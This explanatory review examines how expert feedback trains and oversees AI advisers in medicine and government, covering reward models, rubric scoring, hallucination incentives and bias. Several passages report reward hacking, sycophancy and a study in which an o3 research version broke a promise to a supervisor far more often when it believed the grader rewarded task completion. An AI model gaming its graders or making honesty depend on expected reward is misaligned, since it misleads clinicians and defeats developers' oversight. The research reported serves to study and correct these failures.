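# Human feedback and oversight for black-box AI models in high-stakes advisory roles

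## What is a black-box adviser, and where do people enter the loop?

A black-box model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that produces outputs anyone can observe, but nobody can reliably tell from its internals why it produced them. It has an advisory role when it makes recommendations and a person or body decides. Doctors, lawyers, officials and legislators now take such advice, mostly from large language models, which are programs that respond to text with text. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person's judgement is part of the model's training, testing or use.

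A family doctor treating a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection might type the history into a chat window and ask what to prescribe. The AI might recommend ordering a urine test and starting nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, at 100 milligrams by mouth twice a day for five days. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) use a simplified case like this to explain a safety test they built from questions physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. They observe that doctors increasingly put such questions to AI.

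Many people shape a model's answer before the doctor reads it. Engineers train the model on text, people hired by the company judge its practice answers, and others test it. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes scoring its models on realistic health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. The doctor, though, makes the decision. In *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, a help page for the version of its chatbot offered to verified American clinicians, OpenAI tells users that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information as appropriate. OpenAI also promises not to train its models on what clinicians type there, so a doctor who spots a wrong dose protects one patient, but the next doctor to ask may get the same wrong dose.

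The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on how many doctors do this. It covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% is for "awareness or use", and matches the 72% plus the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of the use is clerical. Use for advice is less common: 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it to assist diagnosis.

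Later figures are higher. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily, though the company behind it, the physicians' network Doximity, has a commercial interest in the result. Usage logs do not rely on self-reports. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Anupam Jena and colleagues examined 270 million queries from American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinical information. The service's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty.

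### How a language model is made, and why its reasons stay hidden

Engineers begin with a network, a long chain of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a passage reads "nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily", and the network gives "twice" a probability of 0.2 after "mg". The training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 1.61. If the probability were 0.5, the penalty would be 0.69. The program then calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter slightly to reduce the penalty, and makes those changes. This process, called pretraining, continues over trillions of tokens and rewards the network for predicting the text, whether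 or not the text is true.

A pretrained network can continue a document but does not yet answer questions well. People then judge its answers by comparing them or grading them against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and further training adjusts the network's parameters to favour answers that score well. In medicine, the judges may be doctors. In *ClinAlign* (2026), for example, physicians revised rubrics that a program had drafted for medical questions.

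A trained network is a very long list of numbers. No single number holds a rule such as "reduce the dose if the kidneys are failing"; what the network has learned about kidneys is spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes. Some companies publish the whole list, but that does not help a doctor understand the model's advice. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) quotes a remark from 2016 that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably understand why it came out as it did, even if every weight is open to inspection. Today's language models are far larger than the systems that prompted the remark. Researchers can trace parts of the computation inside some of them, but not reliably enough to audit a prescription. The doctor can ask the model for its reasons and will get a fluent explanation. But the model produces that explanation token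 by token, just as it produced the dose, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the dose.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models confidently described medical images they had not been given. Bias is systematic error, or unjustified difference in treatment, that affects particular groups or views. Ross's example is COMPAS, software that informs American judges by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported apparent racial bias in its scores, and its maker disputed the finding. Ross points out that deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because a combination such as postcode and university can stand in for race.

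Neither term covers an answer that is merely incomplete. If the model recommends the right antibiotic at the right dose but leaves out the warning signs that should bring the patient back, it has stated nothing false and disadvantaged no group. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. They are harder to catch than false statements because the doctor has to notice something that is not on the screen.

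### Advice and automated decisions

A prediction can go to a person who weighs it or directly into a rule that triggers an action. The political theorist Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, finds both arrangements in government, where machine learning now affects immigration, welfare, taxation, policing and child protection. In a survey Pamuk cites, 45% of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with such tools by 2020. The line between advice and decisions looks clear in the doctor's case. The model's text is advice because no pharmacy will dispense a drug based on it. If software placed the order automatically, the same text would amount to a decision.

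It can be impossible for outsiders to tell whether an AI tool is advising officials or effectively making the decision. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and of revoking the visas of those it found. Pamuk notes reports of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and did not explain what part the tool played, so a student could not know whether an official had considered the output or approved it without doing so. AI advice may also become the decision in medicine. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards having clinicians audit AI recommendations instead of reviewing each one, because there are too many recommendations and too few clinicians. In cases that are not audited, no clinician would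 then review the recommendation before it took effect.

### Four points at which people can correct the model

People can intervene during training, during evaluation, when a professional reviews an individual answer, and when a group decides together. Corrections at these points differ in how widely they apply.

Feedback given during training has the widest effect. When physicians give low ratings to answers that ignore kidney function, the model's parameters change, and so do its later answers to every doctor who uses it. The physicians' mistakes affect those answers just as widely. The company chooses the few people who give this feedback, and the doctor with the infected patient will never learn who they were.

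Evaluation measures a model without altering it. Wu and colleagues assembled 4,249 possible actions for 100 cases in ten specialties, and at least three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model errs if it recommends an action that the physicians scored 3 or lower, or omits one that they scored 7 or higher. Across 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. Even the worst system did better than doing nothing, which carried that potential in 37% of cases. These figures assume that someone follows the advice exactly. They protect patients only if someone acts on them, for example if the developer retrains the model or a hospital declines to buy it.

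The doctor reviews each output and knows things about the patient that neither trainers nor testers could. This review corrects one answer at a time. It is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy makes this bias worse, because a reviewer who has seen many good answers has less reason to suspect the next. Time pressure further reduces scrutiny.

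The last point where people enter the loop is collective decision-making. A hospital board can decide whether doctors may use the tool and for what. A medical society, a regulator or a citizens' panel can help set the rules that a model must follow. A legislature that consults a machine adviser can still debate its advice and vote it down. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of physicians wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice, and another 30% wanted responsibility for it. Pamuk is concerned with people who have no say in such decisions. She argues that technical disclosure about a model mostly empowers the specialists who can read it, and that citizens who want to contest a system need a justification, in terms they can follow, of how it distributes benefits and burdens and by what politically chosen standard.

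### Epistemic loops

All four corrections assume that the people making them have some way to learn the truth independently of the model, but this assumption can fail. The term "epistemic loop" has no settled definition. Here it means a cycle in which advice changes beliefs, records or skills, which then affect how later advice is produced or corrected.

An experiment on doctors shows how such a cycle could start. *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (DHInsights, 2026) describes work by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI sorted patients with a fictitious disease by high or low sensitivity to a treatment, and recommended more doses for the high-sensitivity group. The sorting was wrong, because the treatment worked moderately well in both groups. Doctors who watched the results still judged it highly effective in the patients the AI had labelled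 sensitive. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect. Viñas and colleagues accept that the effect may be weaker in real practice, especially in specialties where doctors adjust treatment constantly. But if a doctor recorded the mistaken judgement in a patient's notes, those notes would seem to confirm the AI's error to anyone who later used them to train or test a model.

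Pamuk describes a feedback loop that doesn't depend on anyone holding a mistaken belief. Officials can explain an algorithm's refusal by telling the applicant which changes would have reversed it, such as having more money in the bank or spending more days in the country. Applicants who make those changes fit the algorithm better, so its accuracy improves and the case for reforming it becomes harder to make.

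### Opaque machines and opaque experts

Patients seldom follow their doctor's reasoning and would need something close to medical training to judge it independently, but people still consider it reasonable for them to take the prescribed medicine. Ross builds a defence of black-box advice on this fact, drawing on a claim the philosopher John Hardwig made in 1985. Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if the layperson has not carried out the inquiry, could not carry it out, and could not assess the evidence. Ross argues that deference is reasonable because the expert is trustworthy, which societies have institutions to establish. On this view, transparency is valuable mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness. If people can establish a model's trustworthiness by other means, its opacity alone does not disqualify it.

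Ross would allow an opaque model for a high-stakes task only where no transparent process could do the task equally well, and where the benefits of success outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone. Many systems already in use may not meet these conditions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross quotes, wrote in 2019 that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. She was referring to models that predict an outcome from a table of data, however, and no existing transparent program comes close to opaque models at answering a doctor's question in ordinary language.

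Critics of the comparison can reply that human experts have credentials, liability and a track record: a board examined the doctor and can withdraw the licence, a court can award damages for negligence, and colleagues have seen years of the doctor's work. Ross concedes much of this, granting that society's experience with opaque AI is short and "checkered". Ross suggests, among other things, counting epochs, the passes that a training program makes over its data, as a substitute for the passage of time. This is unconvincing, since repeated passes over old data don't show how the advice turned out for new patients. Products also change faster than a record can accumulate. OpenAI released one version of its free chatbot model in March 2026 and a better one in May, so what doctors had learned about the first version's failings was out of date within about two months.

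A deeper difference is that a specialist's reasoning is opaque to the patient but not to other specialists, who sit on the licensing boards and can question it line by line. Nobody can question a language model's reasoning that way, so whoever certifies one has to judge it by its outputs and rely on testing far more than medicine has ever relied on examinations. Ross also suggests that several independently built models might check one another, as independent doctors do. This is more promising, though models that learn from much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

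Liability remains unsettled. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures that would make them trust AI more. For now, developers such as OpenAI leave the clinician responsible, under their own licence, for the model's answer. This works best when the doctor could have produced the answer unaided, as with a simple urinary infection. In the OpenEvidence logs, however, clinicians often ask about fields in which they have no specific expertise, which puts them closer to Hardwig's layperson than to the expert.

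## How does expert feedback change a model in training, and does it reduce hallucination?

Training on physicians' judgements can greatly improve a model's answers, as measured by the physicians' own standard. It reduces hallucination only if that standard penalizes a false statement more than a missing one, which the most common scoring methods do not do.

### From a comparison to a reward model

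The classic method starts from comparisons. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Christiano and colleagues (2017) and to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a model writes two replies to the doctor with the infected patient. In reply a, it asks about kidney function before recommending nitrofurantoin, which doctors avoid when the kidneys are failing. In reply b, it gives the dose without asking. A physician reads both and prefers a.

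That judgement covers two replies, and training needs scores for a vast number of replies that nobody will read. Developers therefore train a reward model, a separate network that takes a question and a reply and outputs a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to the physician's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

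The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If the reward model scores reply a at 2 and reply b at 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a physician will prefer a. The physician did prefer a, so the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the penalty 1.31. The training program adjusts the reward model to shrink this penalty over thousands of comparisons, much as pretraining shrinks the penalty for badly predicted words.

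The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model can learn that one reply is better than another without learning whether either is true. If both replies cite the same invented statistic, the physician's choice between them provides no information about that statistic.

### Trading reward against drift

Next, the model being trained writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is reinforcement learning. Left unchecked, it would push the model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model overrates. Developers often subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, write out an objective of this kind for health models. In simplified form, training maximises:

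average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities for the same replies differ. It is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model writes the careful reply 20% of the time and the hasty one 80%, and the careful reply earns one more point of reward, the careful reply's share rises to 40% with β at 1 and to 93% with β at 0.25. Lowering β gives more weight to the judges' preferences and to any mistakes in the reward model, while raising it preserves more of the starting model's faults.

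Many recent medical projects use a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to one question, often eight, and the program compares each reply's score with the group's average. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.16. The best reply gets a weight of about +1.2 in the update, the worst gets about −1.2, and the middle two get zero. A reply only needs to beat the group's average, so a bad answer can be reinforced when the rest are worse. If all the replies score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. Zhu and colleagues handle exact ties by having another model compare the replies in pairs.

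### Rubrics in place of a single preference

A rubric lists a physician's reasons for choosing one reply over another, which a preference alone does not record. A language model acting as judge checks a reply against each item in the rubric, and the program combines the verdicts into a reward.

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. Each item has a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things the reply should not do. The program adds up the weights of the items that the judge found in the reply, subtracts the sum of all the negative weights, and divides by the sum of all the weights with their signs ignored, to give a score between 0 and 1.

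A rubric for advising a patient whose notes record failing kidneys might have three items: the reply recommends an antibiotic that is safe for this patient (+10), lists the warning signs that should bring the patient back (+5), and recommends nitrofurantoin (−10). Totals can range from −10 to 15, so they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by adding 10 and dividing by 25. A reply that recommends nitrofurantoin and lists the warning signs scores (5 − 10 + 10) / 25, or 0.2, while a reply that does neither scores 10 / 25, or 0.4. Without the negative item, the dangerous reply would earn a third of the marks and the empty one would earn none. The empty reply therefore scores higher only if whoever wrote the rubric anticipated the harmful error and included a penalty for it.

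Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time. Yang and colleagues reduced that time by condensing rubric items written by physicians into 29 general principles, such as staying faithful to the available evidence. A program then selects the principles relevant to each question.

### What the physicians' work bought in ClinAlign

*ClinAlign* describes in detail the work that went into physicians' rubrics and the results. Researchers at Ant Group and two universities collected 103,575 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with competing replies, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out 7,034 medical cases. Three physicians then judged each pair of replies. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, was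 0.47. The physicians agreed with the original users' preferences less often, in 60% to 64% of cases.

GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each case from the question, the two replies and the physicians' majority choice. One physician marked errors and gaps in the draft, another audited the changes, and they repeated the process if they disagreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours in total and cost $15,173. This is about $2 and five and a half minutes per case, which is not much time to check a draft of 7 to 20 items and audit the changes.

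The researchers used these rubrics to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They tested it mainly on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians, and on HealthBench-Hard, its most difficult portion. They also used LLMEval-Med, which scores safety and ethics separately from reasoning.

| Training of the small model | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
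|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% | 39.2% |
| Machine-drafted rubrics | 21.2% | 46.9% | 85.3% | 39.2% |
| Physician-revised rubrics | 22.9% | 51.0% | 81.7% | 46.1% |
| Rubrics generated from 119 principles | 24.4% | 51.1% | 80.7% | 42.2% |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 87.2% | 44.7% |

On HealthBench-Hard, the machine-drafted rubrics account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained, and physicians' edits account for the other 1.7. GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts after seeing which reply the physicians preferred, so the 1.7 points measure only the value of editing the rubrics. The comparison doesn't show how well drafts made without any physician input would have done. Editing helped more on the overall HealthBench score and on reasoning, but the safety and ethics score was lower with the edited rubrics. This seems at odds with the researchers' view that physicians'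 edits made the model's behaviour more consistent where safety was at stake.

The principles in the table's last two rows also came from the physicians' rubrics. Researchers grouped similar items, and physicians refined the summaries. These principles did about as well as the case-by-case rubrics on the same questions, and could then be used to produce rubrics for thousands of questions that no physician had reviewed.

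Using expert rubrics to score the model's answers also worked better than giving it good answers to copy. In a pilot, the researchers trained the same small model to imitate 9,000 replies that GPT-5.1 had written while able to see HealthBench's rubrics. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it made no lasting progress on questions it had not seen.

None of these scores measures hallucination separately. A model can gain on HealthBench by covering more of what the physicians asked for, even if it also makes more false statements. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 for rubric items in a "positive, additive form". Under such a rubric, a reply that gets an item wrong usually loses no more points than one that leaves it out.

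### Why grading can teach guessing

Hallucination begins before any expert gives feedback. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on the error rate of a pretrained model whose probabilities match its training text well. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A medical model has much the same problem with a rare drug interaction that appears in a single case report.

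A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. Whether it does depends on the marks. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than c / (1 + c), where c is the penalty for an error. With c at 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. With c at 1, the model must be more than 50% confident for answering to raise its expected score. The threshold rises to 75% with c at 3 and 90% with c at 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, a guess has an expected score of 0.6 points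 when errors carry no penalty and -0.6 when the penalty is 3.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who selects or trains models to do well on such tests favours guessing. The researchers argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change this much as long as the main tests reward guessing. They propose that the main tests state the penalty for errors in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

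The proposal depends on models being able to estimate how likely they are to be right. Pretraining tends to provide this ability, but reinforcement learning can damage it. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) gave on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was worse. Somebody must also choose c. Ideally the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it could do, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general tests because the harm varies with the problem and the user. In medicine, however, physicians could at least say that a wrong dose deserves a larger penalty than a wrong date for a drug's approval.

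The same arithmetic applies to rubrics. Most judges give 1 point if a reply satisfies an item and 0 if it does not, so c is 0. Zhu and colleagues instead had the judge mark each item correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). This raises c to 1, so a model gains from addressing an item only if its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold is still low for a drug dose. In their example, a reply with two items right and one wrong gets the same average as a reply with one right and two missing. With the same rubrics, the change raised their small model's score on HealthBench-Hard from 32.7% to 36.4%, though they ran each training only once and the score does not count false statements.

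### Does hallucination fall?

The most direct test comes from Baichuan's developers, who trained an earlier model, Baichuan-M2, mainly on rubric rewards. *Baichuan-M3* reports that once M2 satisfied the common rubric items, training led it to add rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which raised the risk of hallucination.

The developers added a fact-checker for the new model. One program splits each reply into separate factual claims. Another searches clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. If the reward were simply reduced by the share of bad claims, a model could lower that share by padding its reply with true but useless statements, or by saying very little. The developers therefore merge repeated claims, give more weight to central ones, and phase the penalty in according to the rubric score. The penalty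 hardly applies below a score of about 0.75 and applies almost in full above 0.95.

With the fact-checking reward, the share of the model's claims that sources refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share left uncertain fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. Training can thus roughly halve the rate of false claims with little effect on the rest of the answer. However, the company tested the model with a stricter version of the checker it had used in training, so some of the gain may reflect adaptation to that checker. The training version also reused earlier verdicts for claims that looked equivalent. The developers acknowledge that it could treat claims with slightly different doses as the same, which is a worrying error in medicine, and they tried to correct for this.

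The signal that halved the false claims came from the checker, which compared claims with published sources, and not from physicians. Human experts did approve some of the rubric items. The published sources also contain expert knowledge, which specialists had assembled and reviewed before the model existed. A physician comparing two fluent replies in a few minutes cannot look up every claim in them.

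The developers also compared the model's false claims with the knowledge it seemed to hold internally. After the fact-checking training, 44.9% of its refuted claims matched that internal knowledge, a higher share than before. They conclude that the training taught the model few new facts and mostly made it stick to what it had already learned. This fits the abstention calculation, in which changing the marks changes when a model should answer but adds no knowledge. Such a model would still repeat errors from training text that was wrong or out of date.

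Training a general model on more medical text is a different remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median general model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the median medical model. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives the same two medians, so it probably repeats this comparison rather than confirming it. It adds that the two groups did not differ significantly in general performance, but a comparison of so few models could easily miss a real difference.

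The comparison is weak evidence of what medical training does to a given model. The general models included o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were recent and capable at the time, whereas the medical ones included Meditron and MedAlpaca, which researchers had built from older open models in 2023. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* has the same limitation. It found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warns that the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability, so the result does not show that medical training fails.

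A fairer test keeps the underlying model the same. Google's MedGemma 4B is a medical version of its general model Gemma 3 4B. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, three physicians rated the replies to each open-ended medical question and found 15.4% of MedGemma's replies inaccurate, compared with 18.5% of Gemma's. The improvement is modest, and the researchers caution that ratings vary between physicians. However, *MedVH* found that medical image models fine-tuned on small medical datasets hallucinated more than general models, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. A good score on medical questions is therefore weak evidence that a model won't invent findings.

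Corrected mistakes can also help a model without changing its parameters. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested BioMistral, a medical model, on 962 questions about patients' discharge summaries, and it got 348 wrong. Nearly all the wrong answers contained factual errors, and 82% showed incomplete reasoning, but only 5% invented a source. Accuracy fell from 74% with one summary to 39% with three. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked the answers, and its marks matched the majority view of three medical students on 94 of the 100 answers they checked.

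The researchers then tried to use these errors to improve five models. Showing a model a similar case with a past mistake and its correction did little, and sometimes made its answers worse. A longer procedure worked better. The model criticised its own answer and, if it found an error, rewrote the answer with a correct example in view. It kept the new version only if it judged that version better. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for three of the five models. BioMistral had the lowest accuracy throughout and gained little. It often could not follow the instruction to find its own mistake, and produced unrelated biomedical text instead. Liao and colleagues think this is partly due to its medical training and its inability to take in long documents.

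A stricter penalty for false statements may also lead to more omissions, which already caused most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' test. A model that leaves out a doubtful warning avoids a possible hallucination, but the doctor may then miss a real danger. Stating the warning and its uncertainty would help the doctor more, but training encourages this only if the rubric rewards it.

### Agreement, padding and pleasing the grader

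Feedback can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with the person asking even when that person is wrong. Suppose a doctor asks which dose of nitrofurantoin to give a patient whose kidneys are failing, wrongly assuming that the drug is suitable. A rater who makes the same mistake will prefer a reply that gives a dose over one that objects, because it looks more helpful. With enough choices like this, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the trained model then accepts false premises on other subjects too. Expert raters probably reward fewer of these replies, at least within their own specialty. The physicians in *ClinAlign* disagreed with the original users on more than a third of the pairs, so the choice of raters matters a good deal.

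Reward hacking means raising the score that training rewards without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a medical rubric can cause it. The researchers trained a small model for 300 steps on rubrics that add up points item by item. Its score on HealthBench's detailed items rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, measure whether a reply gets the main decision right and states it clearly.

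The model's replies had become four times as long. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote about 2,000 characters before first advising the user to call an ambulance. The reward explains this behaviour, because a model can make up for missing an emergency by adding a few easy reminders. When the researchers edited replies by hand-picked rules before any training, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

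Cutting the replies by 42% did not restore the lost quality, so length alone was not the cause. Raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model restored it only when the penalty was so high that the model stopped learning. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by changing how the points added up. They kept the wording of the items but sorted them into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the reply satisfied every item in it. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

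Language models did all the grading in this study, so clinicians might judge the replies differently. But two of the models compared the replies without seeing any rubric, and both chose the untrained model's medical answers more often, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. The result also casts doubt on gains measured only by HealthBench's detailed items, including the main result in *ClinAlign*, because a higher score doesn't rule out that the replies got worse. Training in *ClinAlign* usually stopped within about 20 steps, though, which may have left less time for padding to develop, and scores on other tests rose too.

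Even a well-written rubric can fail if the judge misapplies it. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a particular rubric item and had a language model delete everything that satisfied it. When two judges marked the replies again, one still gave credit for 82.0% of the items and the other for 69.8%. In one example, the judge gave credit for asking where a patient lived, although the reply said only that guidelines differ between regions. Some of the retained credit may reflect incomplete deletions, but the training results also suggest a real problem, because the reward kept rising while three stronger judges found that the replies satisfied less of the rubric. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, which supplied the training cases, but their expertise reached the model only through the judge, whose errors distorted it.

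Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that such a model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like a model that shares its developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what they intended. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

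In this test, a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would earn reward. The open model gpt-oss-120b became more than twice as sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted after training that rewarded cheating on tests.

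These models were research versions from a training run meant to raise capability. They had not had the safety training that a released model receives, and their tasks were not medical. But a medical model could learn the same lesson from physicians' marks. If it admits uncertainty only because it expects a grader to reward that, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what it will tell a doctor when it expects no grading, or expects a grader who prefers a confident answer.

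## Does expert feedback reduce bias or pass on the experts' own?

Expert feedback can remove biases that most raters recognise, but it tends to leave in place those that the raters share or that only a few of them notice. Recent models still give noticeably different advice when researchers change only a patient's race, sex or housing.

### Where bias comes from

A network that learns to predict text also learns the associations in it, including prejudiced ones. *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models* cites early text models that predicted hospital for a belligerent white patient and prison for a belligerent African American one. Models can learn clinicians' habits in the same way. In 2023, *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* reported that two models, asked to choose pain relief for chest pain, both offered weaker drugs to a Black patient than to a white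 one. Doctors' prescribing has shown similar disparities, and the models may have learned the pattern from it.

A developer can also choose the wrong target, meaning the quantity that counts as a correct answer. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for programmes offering extra nursing and primary care. The algorithm's designers used past patients' spending as a stand-in for medical need, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors easily and costs $8,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. An algorithm that predicts both sums perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier.

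*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this error on a large scale. The algorithm predicted spending, and unequal access to care had kept spending on Black patients low, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better spending data would not have helped, because the fault was in choosing to predict spending.

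The third source of bias is the people who give feedback. A model that learns from human ratings is trained to match the raters' judgement, including what they overlook or take for granted. Their feedback can correct a prejudice in the training text only if they recognise it as a prejudice.

### How majority labels treat a minority view

Suppose a reply suggests that a patient is exaggerating pain. Of the available raters, 80% find it acceptable. The other 20% object, because they know the research on undertreated pain. The developer picks three raters at random and records the majority's verdict. The objection prevails only if at least two of the three come from the 20%, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

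| Raters per reply | Chance that the majority label follows the 80% | Chance that at least one rater objects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 67.2% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 91.4% |

When more raters are hired, it becomes more likely that someone will object, but less likely that the objection will affect the result. The calculation doesn't include how strong the objectors' reasons are.

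Developers can avoid majority labels by training the reward model on every rater's choice, but this only partly helps, because reinforcement learning can still exaggerate the majority's preference. If 80% of physicians prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices best when A scores ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, points higher. Suppose the model began by writing the two replies equally often. If training reached its optimum, the model would write A 80% of the time with β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, set to 1. With β at 0.25, it would write A 99.6% of the time.

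Whether outvoting a rater is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three kinds of cause: unclear instructions or careless work, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. A majority vote improves the label when it overrules a careless rater, but makes it worse when it overrules someone who knows more or who belongs to the group at risk. Physicians split two to one in nearly half the cases in *ClinAlign*, but vote counts don't show what caused each split.

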